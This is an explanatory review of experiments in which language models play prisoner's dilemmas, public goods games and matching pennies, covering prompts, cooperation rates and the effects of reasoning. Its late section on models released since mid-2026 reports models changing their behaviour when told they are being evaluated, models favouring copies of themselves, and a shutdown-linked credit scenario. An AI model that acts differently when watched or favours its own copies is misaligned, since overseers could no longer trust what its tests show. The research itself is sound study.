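# How language-model agents cooperate and compete in strategic games, including Stackelberg games

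## The games and how a language model plays them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists have long used a few standard games to study how people cooperate, bargain and compete. In the last few years, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a description of the game and chooses a move, and a program calculates the score. The interest is partly practical, because companies now deploy models as agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their users. Researchers can use games to study, under controlled conditions, how such an agent chooses when its interests only partly match another party's. They can also compare its choices with exact theoretical predictions for many of these games, and with decades of results from human players for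 most of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The game that researchers use most has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice, and each then receives a payoff, a number that stands for how much the outcome is worth to that player. A common version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
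| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others do. Defection is the best response to either action here, so it is called dominant. The same holds for the column player, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 each, though they would both get 3 by cooperating.

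Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection while the other cooperates rises from 3 to 5. Games like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does, are called social dilemmas.

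Players in the prisoner's dilemma have little need to predict their opponent, because defection is the better move whatever the other side does. Many other games require players to predict what their opponent will do. Theorists describe limited forecasting with level-k reasoning, in which a level-k player best-responds to players of level k−1. The order of moves can also matter. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing.

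### When the game repeats

Most experiments with language models run the dilemma for several rounds, commonly ten, and the players see what happened in earlier rounds. Repetition lets players punish or reward each other for past moves. Whether repetition changes the theoretical prediction depends on whether the players know when the game will end.

If both players know that round ten is the last, both defect in it, because nothing they do there can affect a later round. In round nine, each player knows that the other will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating has no benefit and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the start. This is called backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best response at every step. Two players who follow it collect 10 points each over ten rounds, compared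 with 30 each for two who cooperate throughout.

Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in every round, and John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. In modern experiments with a fixed number of rounds, human cooperation falls as the end approaches, typically to 10 to 20 percent in the final round.

With no known last round the induction has nowhere to start, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. The standard demonstration uses an unforgiving strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. The players also need a way to weigh the future. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, states how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides, work through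 the case with exactly the payoffs above. A player who keeps cooperating against grim trigger receives 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now receives 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

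The numerator is what a defector gains in the current round, and the denominator is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round, as Nash noted in his comments on the RAND report. In that case, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a game that has a 50% chance of continuing after each round and lasts two rounds on average.

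The threat of permanent defection is believable because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium once it has begun. For the same reason, defecting in every round from the start is also an equilibrium of the endless game. When the condition holds, self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but they won't necessarily do so. The condition doesn't apply to an experiment whose prompt announces ten rounds, where the equilibrium is to defect in every round.

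### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each token contributed becomes 1.6 tokens, so every player gets 0.4. The contributor gives up 1 token and gets back 0.4, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

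If everyone gives everything, the pool of 40 grows to 64 and each player leaves with 16, compared with 10 if nobody gives. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pool of 30 grows to 48 and each share is 12, so the givers leave with 12 and the free rider with 22. Keeping everything is the dominant choice when a giver gets back less than 1 for each unit given, and giving helps the group when four times that return is above 1. Experimenters vary the return between those limits to change how much a player loses by giving. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in a battery of 38 games for 25 models.

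### One trial, from prompt to score

A language model receives all its information about the game as text. A trial consists of assembling that text, sending it to the model, and turning the reply into a move.

Affonso's prompts have three parts. The rules state the payoffs in sentences (for example, if both players choose J, each gets 3 points) and give the total number of rounds. The history lists both players' choices in every earlier round. The last part asks the model for its choice in the current round. The actions are labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, drawn at random for each trial, and their order in the prompt also varies. Otherwise, a preference for a letter or position could be mistaken for a preference for cooperation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses colours for the same purpose, with "blue" for cooperation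 and "yellow" for defection. Its game lasts 100 rounds, with either the same partner throughout or a changing one.

Other researchers name the game in the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) title the prompt "Prisoner's Dilemma", label the actions Cooperate and Defect, show the payoffs in a table and mention that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium.

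Prompts also differ in the goal they state. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos open their prompt with "You are a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs" and tell the model to maximise its own total. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, recast the dilemma as a criminal interrogation in which the numbers are penalties to minimise, and add a line telling the model that it is cooperative or selfish. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, lists the earnings without telling the model to maximise them. These wordings don't change the arithmetic of the games, but a model told to maximise its own points may be following that instruction when it defects.

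The experimenter then sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, high temperatures spread it out, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A repeated prompt should therefore return the same move at temperature zero, so one run is enough. Above zero, researchers need many runs to estimate how often a model picks each action. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used 0.7, with a second set of runs at zero.

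Experimenters also decide how much the model may write before it chooses a move. Some ask for a one-word answer. Others use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. Reasoning models produce long reasoning without this prompt.

A program has to extract the move from the model's reply. Foster prompts the model to end with a fixed sentence naming its choice. Han and colleagues let the models answer freely and prompt them again, up to twice, if the program cannot identify a move. After a third failure, they record a defection. This can only lower measured cooperation, and they capped such cases at 2 percent of decisions in each run.

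A model's opponent can be a copy of itself (self-play), a different model (cross-play) or a fixed program. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and DeepSeek (V3.2) against four fixed programs: one always cooperates, one always defects, one picks at random, and one plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses the same line-up. A fixed program follows the same rule against every model, so differences in the results come from the models. Self-play lacks this control because changing the model changes both players.

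### What researchers measure

Researchers usually summarize a player's behavior by its cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which it picks the cooperative action. This rate depends heavily on the opponent. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, has a cooperation rate of 100 percent against a constant cooperator and 10 percent against a constant defector. Cooperation rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured against comparable opponents.

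Many researchers report two cooperation rates for a model, one for rounds after its partner cooperated and one for rounds after its partner defected. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds that followed a partner's cooperation and 4.5 percent of rounds that followed a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. For GPT-5 Nano the rates were 2.1 and 1.0 percent, so the partner's behaviour made almost no difference. Identifying the strategy behind a record of play is harder, because two tit-for-tat players who never defect leave the same record as two unconditional cooperators. Han and colleagues therefore report only which textbook rule a ten-round record most resembles.

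Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instead measure the straight-line distance from the share of rounds in which each player used each action to the nearest Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the two players cooperate in shares p and q of the rounds, the distance is √(2p² + 2q²). It is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. In their self-play runs with one-word answers, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 2.00. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 0.04, which corresponds to each player cooperating in about one round in fifty.

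A low distance from equilibrium does not guarantee good play, as matching pennies shows. In this game two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who predicts a player's choice can beat it, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. This is a mixed strategy, meaning one that assigns probabilities to actions. At temperature zero, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each played against a copy of itself and settled into strict alternation between heads and tails. Each player showed heads in exactly half the rounds, so the distance from equilibrium was 0.000. But both copies showed the same side in every round, so the player who wins on a match won all 50. The loser could have won every round by shifting its sequence by one.

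Averages over many prompts can mislead in the same way. In November 2026, Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on variants of matching pennies. In the version where the two actions are equally attractive, Gemma 4 picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies when it reasoned before answering. Because Foster had listed each action first equally often, Gemma 4 chose each one half the time on average, as equilibrium requires. Foster therefore also measures exploitability directly, using half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best fixed action and the other half to measure what that action earns. Even when the models could call a random number generator, an opponent playing that action earned roughly 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was not distinguishable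 from zero.

### Choice, motive and the two yardsticks

Prosocial behaviour means choosing what benefits others or the group even though it lowers one's own payoff, whatever the motive. Cooperating in a single round of the dilemma is prosocial in this sense, because the cooperator gives up 1 or 2 points, depending on what the other player does. In a repeated game, cooperating early may not involve a sacrifice, because it may be the most profitable choice. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds in Affonso's games and in none of the tenth rounds, which fits a player that builds trust in order to exploit it later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of tenth rounds. Affonso takes this as a sign that the model treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that it may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction here. The model's written reasoning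 mentions fairness, which gives the first explanation some support, but that text comes from the same system and is not independent evidence of what produced the choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that similar behaviour in people and models can rest on different mechanisms.

Researchers compare a model's play with both equilibria and human averages. In the one-shot dilemma, the equilibrium is zero cooperation, but people cooperate about 37 percent of the time. In public goods games, the equilibrium contribution is also zero, but people contribute 37.7 percent of what they have. A model that cooperates in 37 percent of one-shot games is therefore typical by the human standard but badly wrong by the equilibrium standard. Equilibrium is the natural benchmark for someone who wants an agent that others cannot exploit, while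 human data suits someone who wants a model to stand in for people in a simulated experiment.

The difference between imitating people and playing well is largest in Foster's game. One version raises a player's prize for matching on one action, "Top", to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium that player should still choose Top only half the time, because its mix of actions has to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes have not changed. Human subjects chose Top 96 percent of the time. The six models, reasoning before they answered, chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, so they imitated human subjects very well but were easy to beat. With a base prize of $100, a player who always chooses Top earns $100 a game from an opponent who has noticed, compared with an average of $187.50 in equilibrium.

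## How much models cooperate when given no strategic advice

The simplest way to learn how a model behaves by default is to give it the rules, the payoffs and the history of play, without strategic advice. Early experiments of this kind suggested that language models cooperate more than people do. Later results vary with the model, whether the game repeats and, most of all, how the other player behaves.

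### The early finding that models are "nicer than humans"

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The opponent was a program that cooperated in each round with a fixed probability, which the researchers set at different values from 0 to 1. The goal stated in the prompt was to get the most points in the long run. When quizzed on the payoffs and past rounds, the models were 80 to 100 percent accurate on most questions.

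Llama 2 almost always defected against opponents that cooperated up to 40 percent of the time, but shifted sharply to cooperation once the opponent's rate passed 60 to 70 percent. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even against opponents that mostly defected. Against fairly cooperative opponents, both models played much like unconditional cooperators, while people in comparable conditions tend to play tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Llama 3, by contrast, cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds against every opponent that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds against one that never did.

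So the title fits two of the three models. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Fontana and colleagues took the human strategies from earlier studies instead of having people play the same programs. Those programs ignored past moves, so the models could not influence them through reward or punishment, and defecting in every round would have earned the most. Any cooperation therefore lowered the models' scores, and it could reflect poor play as easily as generosity. One result suggests poor play. When Llama 2 faced a constant defector and had the whole history in its prompt, it defected at first but gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. In contrast to the cooperation seen here, Akata and colleagues had found models particularly unforgiving in repeated games.

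Small open models can cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, and Gemma 7B in 93 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 88 percent with changing partners. People cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. Changing partners sharply reduced cooperation among people but not among the models, and two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini, cooperated more when partners changed. However, the prompt described the model as a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out optimal strategies, so the results may reflect how these models portray people.

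In games played only once, newer models defect more often than the older GPT-4o. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *CoopEval* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 percent of the time. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (August 2026) found that eight newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, from seven developers in all, defected essentially every time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

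Recent models cooperate less than people do in that game, where people cooperate about 37 percent of the time. But Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points, and a model that follows this instruction in a one-shot dilemma has to defect. When each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the same models had a reason to cooperate, and their average payoff rose from 7 percent to 59 percent of the way from the payoff for universal defection to the payoff for universal cooperation.

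### Twenty-five models in repeated games

In April 2026, Affonso published the broadest measurement of repeated play. It covers 25 models from seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) in 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds.

The models scored similarly in games that reward coordination or calculation. In coordination games, which pay both players for making compatible choices, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 in "strategic depth" games, such as the beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

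Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, calculated from the published table. Each rate is an average over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, and a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded. The resource and bar games have no dominant selfish action, so the averages mix strict social dilemmas with looser ones.

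Affonso compares these rates with the human averages for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, which are both 37 to 38 percent. The median model's rate of 38.5 percent is close to these figures, but the comparison is loose because the human prisoner's dilemma figure comes from single encounters, while the models played repeated games, in which cooperating can be in a player's own interest. The human benchmarks for the other games include ultimatum offers of 40 percent, trust-game transfers of about 50 percent and a typical first guess of 37 in the beauty contest.

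The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper models, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, which were larger, played only the fixed programs, with one trial each. The four most cooperative models, all from Anthropic, are among these nine.

The published response rates allow a rough estimate of how much partners' behavior affects a model's cooperation rate. After round 1, 72 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions followed cooperation by its partner, compared with only 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all rounds after the first, Opus cooperated in about 68 percent and Haiku in about 37 percent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did and responded to it at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51 percent. On this estimate, different partners account for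 nearly half of the gap between the two, although a model's own moves also influence how its partners behave. Partners explain less of GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated in only 2.1 percent of rounds even after its partner had cooperated. The nine larger models also differed, with rates from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 to 71.5 percent, although they all faced the same kinds of program.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave three recent models identical scripted partners and found almost no difference in the averages. Over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7 percent of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54.4 percent and Gemini 3 in 52.3 percent. Half of the partners were generous: they always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. The other half were extortionate, cooperating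 just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking the larger share. The models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones. An average near 55 percent therefore says more about the mix of partners than about any of the three models.

### What happens in the last round

Models with similar averages can behave quite differently at the end of a game. Affonso calculated cooperation rates for each of the ten rounds, pooling all opponents. Selected figures, in percent, are:

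| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperate in the first round of every game. Their cooperation rates drop in round 2, probably because several of the fixed programs defect in round 1 and the models defect in return. The rates then decline slowly, with no unusual change in round 10, the final round. People cooperate in only 10 to 20 percent of final rounds.

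Gemini 3 Pro follows a similar path for nine rounds and then defects in every game. Affonso compares this with a theoretical result by Kreps and colleagues, in which a self-interested player cooperates early to keep a good reputation and exploits it at the end. The models' written reasoning shifts at the same point from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, from the first round to the last.

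These three patterns do not cover every model. Affonso counts a model as a continuing cooperator if it cooperates in more than half of tenth rounds, and as a last-round defector if its cooperation rate falls from above 50 percent in round 9 to below 10 percent in round 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets neither condition. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate drops sharply in the last round, much like Gemini 3 Pro's, but from just under 50 percent.

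Backward induction predicts defection in all ten rounds, so GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the textbook solution. But constant defection scores poorly against a partner who reciprocates. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, while cooperating throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting, as Gemini does, earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, the most that any strategy can get from tit-for-tat. Claude's constant cooperation earns 2 points less.

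### Why a model might cooperate in the last round

Affonso's data don't show whether models cooperate in the last round because they have a settled preference for cooperating or because they fail to apply backward induction. The final round itself requires very little induction, since the model only has to notice that no round follows and that defecting has the higher payoff.

De Melo and colleagues provide some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can understand payoffs of this kind. They ran a "harmony game", a variant whose payoffs make cooperation the best action whatever the partner does. Sonnet cooperated in every round, even with extortionate partners, so it was not simply copying them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in the last round with every generous partner and generally defected against extortionate ones. Affonso's figure of 58.9 percent for the same model may therefore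 reflect Sonnet cooperating in the last round with partners that have cooperated and defecting against the others, rather than indecision.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if the experimenters had described the partner as cooperative. If they had described the partner as competitive, its choice depended partly on the facial expressions they showed it after each round. By contrast, Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models always defected in the last round. De Melo and colleagues used a cover story, partner reputations and pictures of faces, and asked for an explanation of every move, so last-round behavior found with one prompt may not carry over to another.

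One-shot games help test whether models cooperate because they prefer to, since there are no later rounds to reason about. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake should cooperate in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every first round of Affonso's repeated games but almost never in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. This is evidence against an unconditional preference for cooperation. The model may still prefer to repay cooperation, since a one-shot partner has not yet done anything to repay, or it may simply have been following the instruction to maximise points.

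*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes how experiments can separate concern for another player from cooperation that serves the model's own interests. The researcher changes only one condition, such as whether anyone will learn of the choice, which should matter only if cooperation is a means to an end. If the model's behaviour changes, self-interest played a part.

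The same approach would work for the final round. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, an experimenter could tell the model plainly that the game ends after the next move and that the partner cannot respond. A model that had overlooked the ending should now defect, while one that values repaying its partner should still cooperate, but less often as cooperating forfeits more points. Explicitly telling the model to maximise points would show whether it can find the selfish move. Affonso registered variations in the stated goal but did not run them at scale.

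### How models respond to a partner's last move

Affonso also groups the models by how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates or defects. The four larger Claude models, which Affonso calls strict reciprocators, cooperated in 89 to 93 percent of rounds after cooperation and 4 to 9 percent after defection. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders". Gemini 3 Flash, for example, cooperated in 83.6 percent of rounds after cooperation and 0.3 percent after defection. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defected, whatever the partner had done. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent).

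Some reciprocators differ only slightly from some grudge-holders. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5 percent of defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8 percent. With about 180 such rounds for each model, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated eight times and Gemini 3 Pro five times. The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash is more reliable because it is based on 1,875 rounds.

Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but the measure can't distinguish that strategy from tit-for-tat, which also defects immediately after every defection by its partner and so would also score zero. When a partner who defected earlier starts cooperating again, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and grim trigger does not, so telling them apart requires looking back further than one round.

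### Changes from one release to the next

In Affonso's data, OpenAI's newer small models cooperated less than its older ones, while Google's newer Flash models cooperated more. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3 percent of rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5 percent, GPT-4.1 Nano in 15.1 percent, GPT-5 Mini in 6.3 percent and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5 percent. Among Google's Flash models, Gemini 2.0 cooperated in 8.3 percent of rounds, Gemini 2.5 in 28.5 percent and Gemini 3 in 56.8 percent.

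Affonso describes the OpenAI trend as a 33-fold decline, but that figure compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Within the Mini line, the cooperation rate falls by a factor of eight, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. This is still a large change, and the comparison is fair because all the Mini models faced the same range of opponents.

The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 percent of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 percent and GPT-5.4 in 48.4 percent. Cooperation among Google's models also stops rising at the top of the range, falling from 56.2 percent of rounds for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes are larger than the margins of error, which are roughly 6 to 10 percentage points with one trial per pairing. The developer and the direction of earlier changes were therefore not enough to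 predict the next model's rate.

These trends are also confounded with model size. Anthropic's two Haiku entries, the same small model with and without extended reasoning, cooperated in about 40 percent of rounds, while its four larger models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 percent. Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with a model's capacity, but the small and large Claude models also faced different opponents, which could account for a good part of the difference.

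### Whether developers' training explains the differences

Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation and attributes the differences to training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust its behaviour, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Anthropic also uses constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Affonso proposes that models have similar strategic skill because they learn from shared text, and that their cooperativeness varies by developer because of the later adjustment.

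The cooperation rates only modestly support the claim about developers. A calculation from the published table shows that the developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in cooperation between the 25 models, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Separating the nine larger models, which faced only fixed programs, from the other sixteen accounts for 36 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a random split. These two groups, which differ in both model size and choice of opponents, therefore predict cooperation about as well as the seven developer groups do.

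Affonso also compared the models' wording, converting 41,520 samples of their written reasoning into word-frequency profiles and using a silhouette score to measure whether models from the same developer resemble each other. The score is near 1 when a model is much closer to its own group than to others, near 0 when the groups overlap, and negative when the model is closer to another group. Across all developers, the score was 0.001, or essentially no grouping, but Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's averaged −0.60. Models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, and this ratio fell to 1.0 when Affonso excluded Anthropic.

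The evidence for a developer's signature comes from only one developer, and may partly reflect which models were tested. All six Anthropic entries are versions 4.5 or 4.6, and two are the same model in different modes. OpenAI's eight range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, and models from several generations could easily differ more. The models' wording also does not closely match their choices. The Haiku models refer to fairness and mutual benefit often, as the larger Claude models do, but they cooperated far less in these experiments.

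Even if cooperation rates clearly clustered by developer, the cause would still be uncertain. Developers differ simultaneously in their training text, model sizes, human raters and safety training, and outsiders see only the finished models. Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the mechanism. A researcher with access to training could test the same model before and after each stage, or train copies of one model with different methods and compare their play. If cooperation changed at the stage that introduces constitutional AI or human feedback, that would directly support the idea that these methods affect cooperation.

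### Models released since mid-2026

No published study appears to report prisoner's dilemma cooperation rates for models released since mid-2026. Foster's November experiments tested some of these models, but they used matching pennies, which has no cooperative action. The closest evidence is from Perrault and Wilder, who tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 in October on a different kind of choice.

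In one simulation, each model has a balance of credits, pays 10 credits per round for its computing costs, and is shut down if the balance falls below zero. The model chooses from a menu of options, each of which sets the tasks and pay for itself and another model. By default, the prompt states that the other model will not learn of the decision, so a generous choice cannot earn a favour in return.

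Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for the other model about as highly as one for itself, almost regardless of how the researchers described that model. It also accepted its own shutdown to keep the other one running. Its choices hardly changed when the researchers told it that future partners would see its record. Perrault and Wilder conclude that reputation and expected favours explain little of its cooperation. Their results fit the idea that Claude models have something like a preference for cooperating, though they come from a later model and a different task than Affonso's.

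GPT 5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own only when the prompt described that model as a continuation or copy of itself, or as having similar goals. It became more generous when its record was public, which suggests that its generosity was partly self-interested. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

These patterns changed in one condition, where the researchers described the scenario as an evaluation that would run many times and score models on the average credits they earned. Sol and GLM gave up much less for others, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models.

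## What step-by-step reasoning does to cooperation

Two studies from 2025 found that language models cooperate less when they reason before choosing. Later results are mixed, partly because "reasoning" can mean three things. An experimenter can ask a model to write out steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), ask it to reconsider its first answer, or use a reasoning model. The first two change only the prompt, but a reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in its training, and often in age and size, so any difference in cooperation between them could have several causes.

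### Asking the same model to reason or reconsider

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested all three in a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and contributes either all or none of them. The contributions are doubled and split equally among the four. The prompt sets no goal and describes everything else, including trust and future interaction, as uncertain.

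OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado also required it to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before answering, and prompted it again whenever it wrote the wrong number of steps. Cooperation fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps. It was 33 percent with 15 steps, so most of the fall came within the first five or six.

In a separate test, GPT-4o answered first and then received the prompt "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Its cooperation rate fell by 57.7 percent, to roughly 40 percent. This result is harder to interpret, because a request to reconsider may suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o almost always cooperated at first, so any tendency to switch answers would lower the rate. Running the same test on a game in which the model starts by defecting would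 show whether reflection favours defection or just switching answers. The chain-of-thought result doesn't have this problem, since the model had no earlier answer to revise. Added randomness alone wouldn't explain that result either, because a model choosing at random would cooperate half the time.

### Comparing ordinary models with reasoning models

Li and Shirado also compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in one-shot games, with the ordinary model first:

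| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because Li and Shirado turned reasoning on and off in a single model. Its cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 points. Cooperation fell much more in the OpenAI and Google pairs, but other changes in training may have contributed. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms because their release dates are close. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December.

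The effect on Claude is clearer in a third game, the dictator game, where the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and cannot respond. Claude gave 41 points on average without extended thinking and 32 with it. The other three reasoning models also gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Reasoning did not always make models less willing to give up points to benefit others. Li and Shirado let models spend points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 punished in all 100, compared with 95 for its non-reasoning model V3.

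### Groups that play for many rounds

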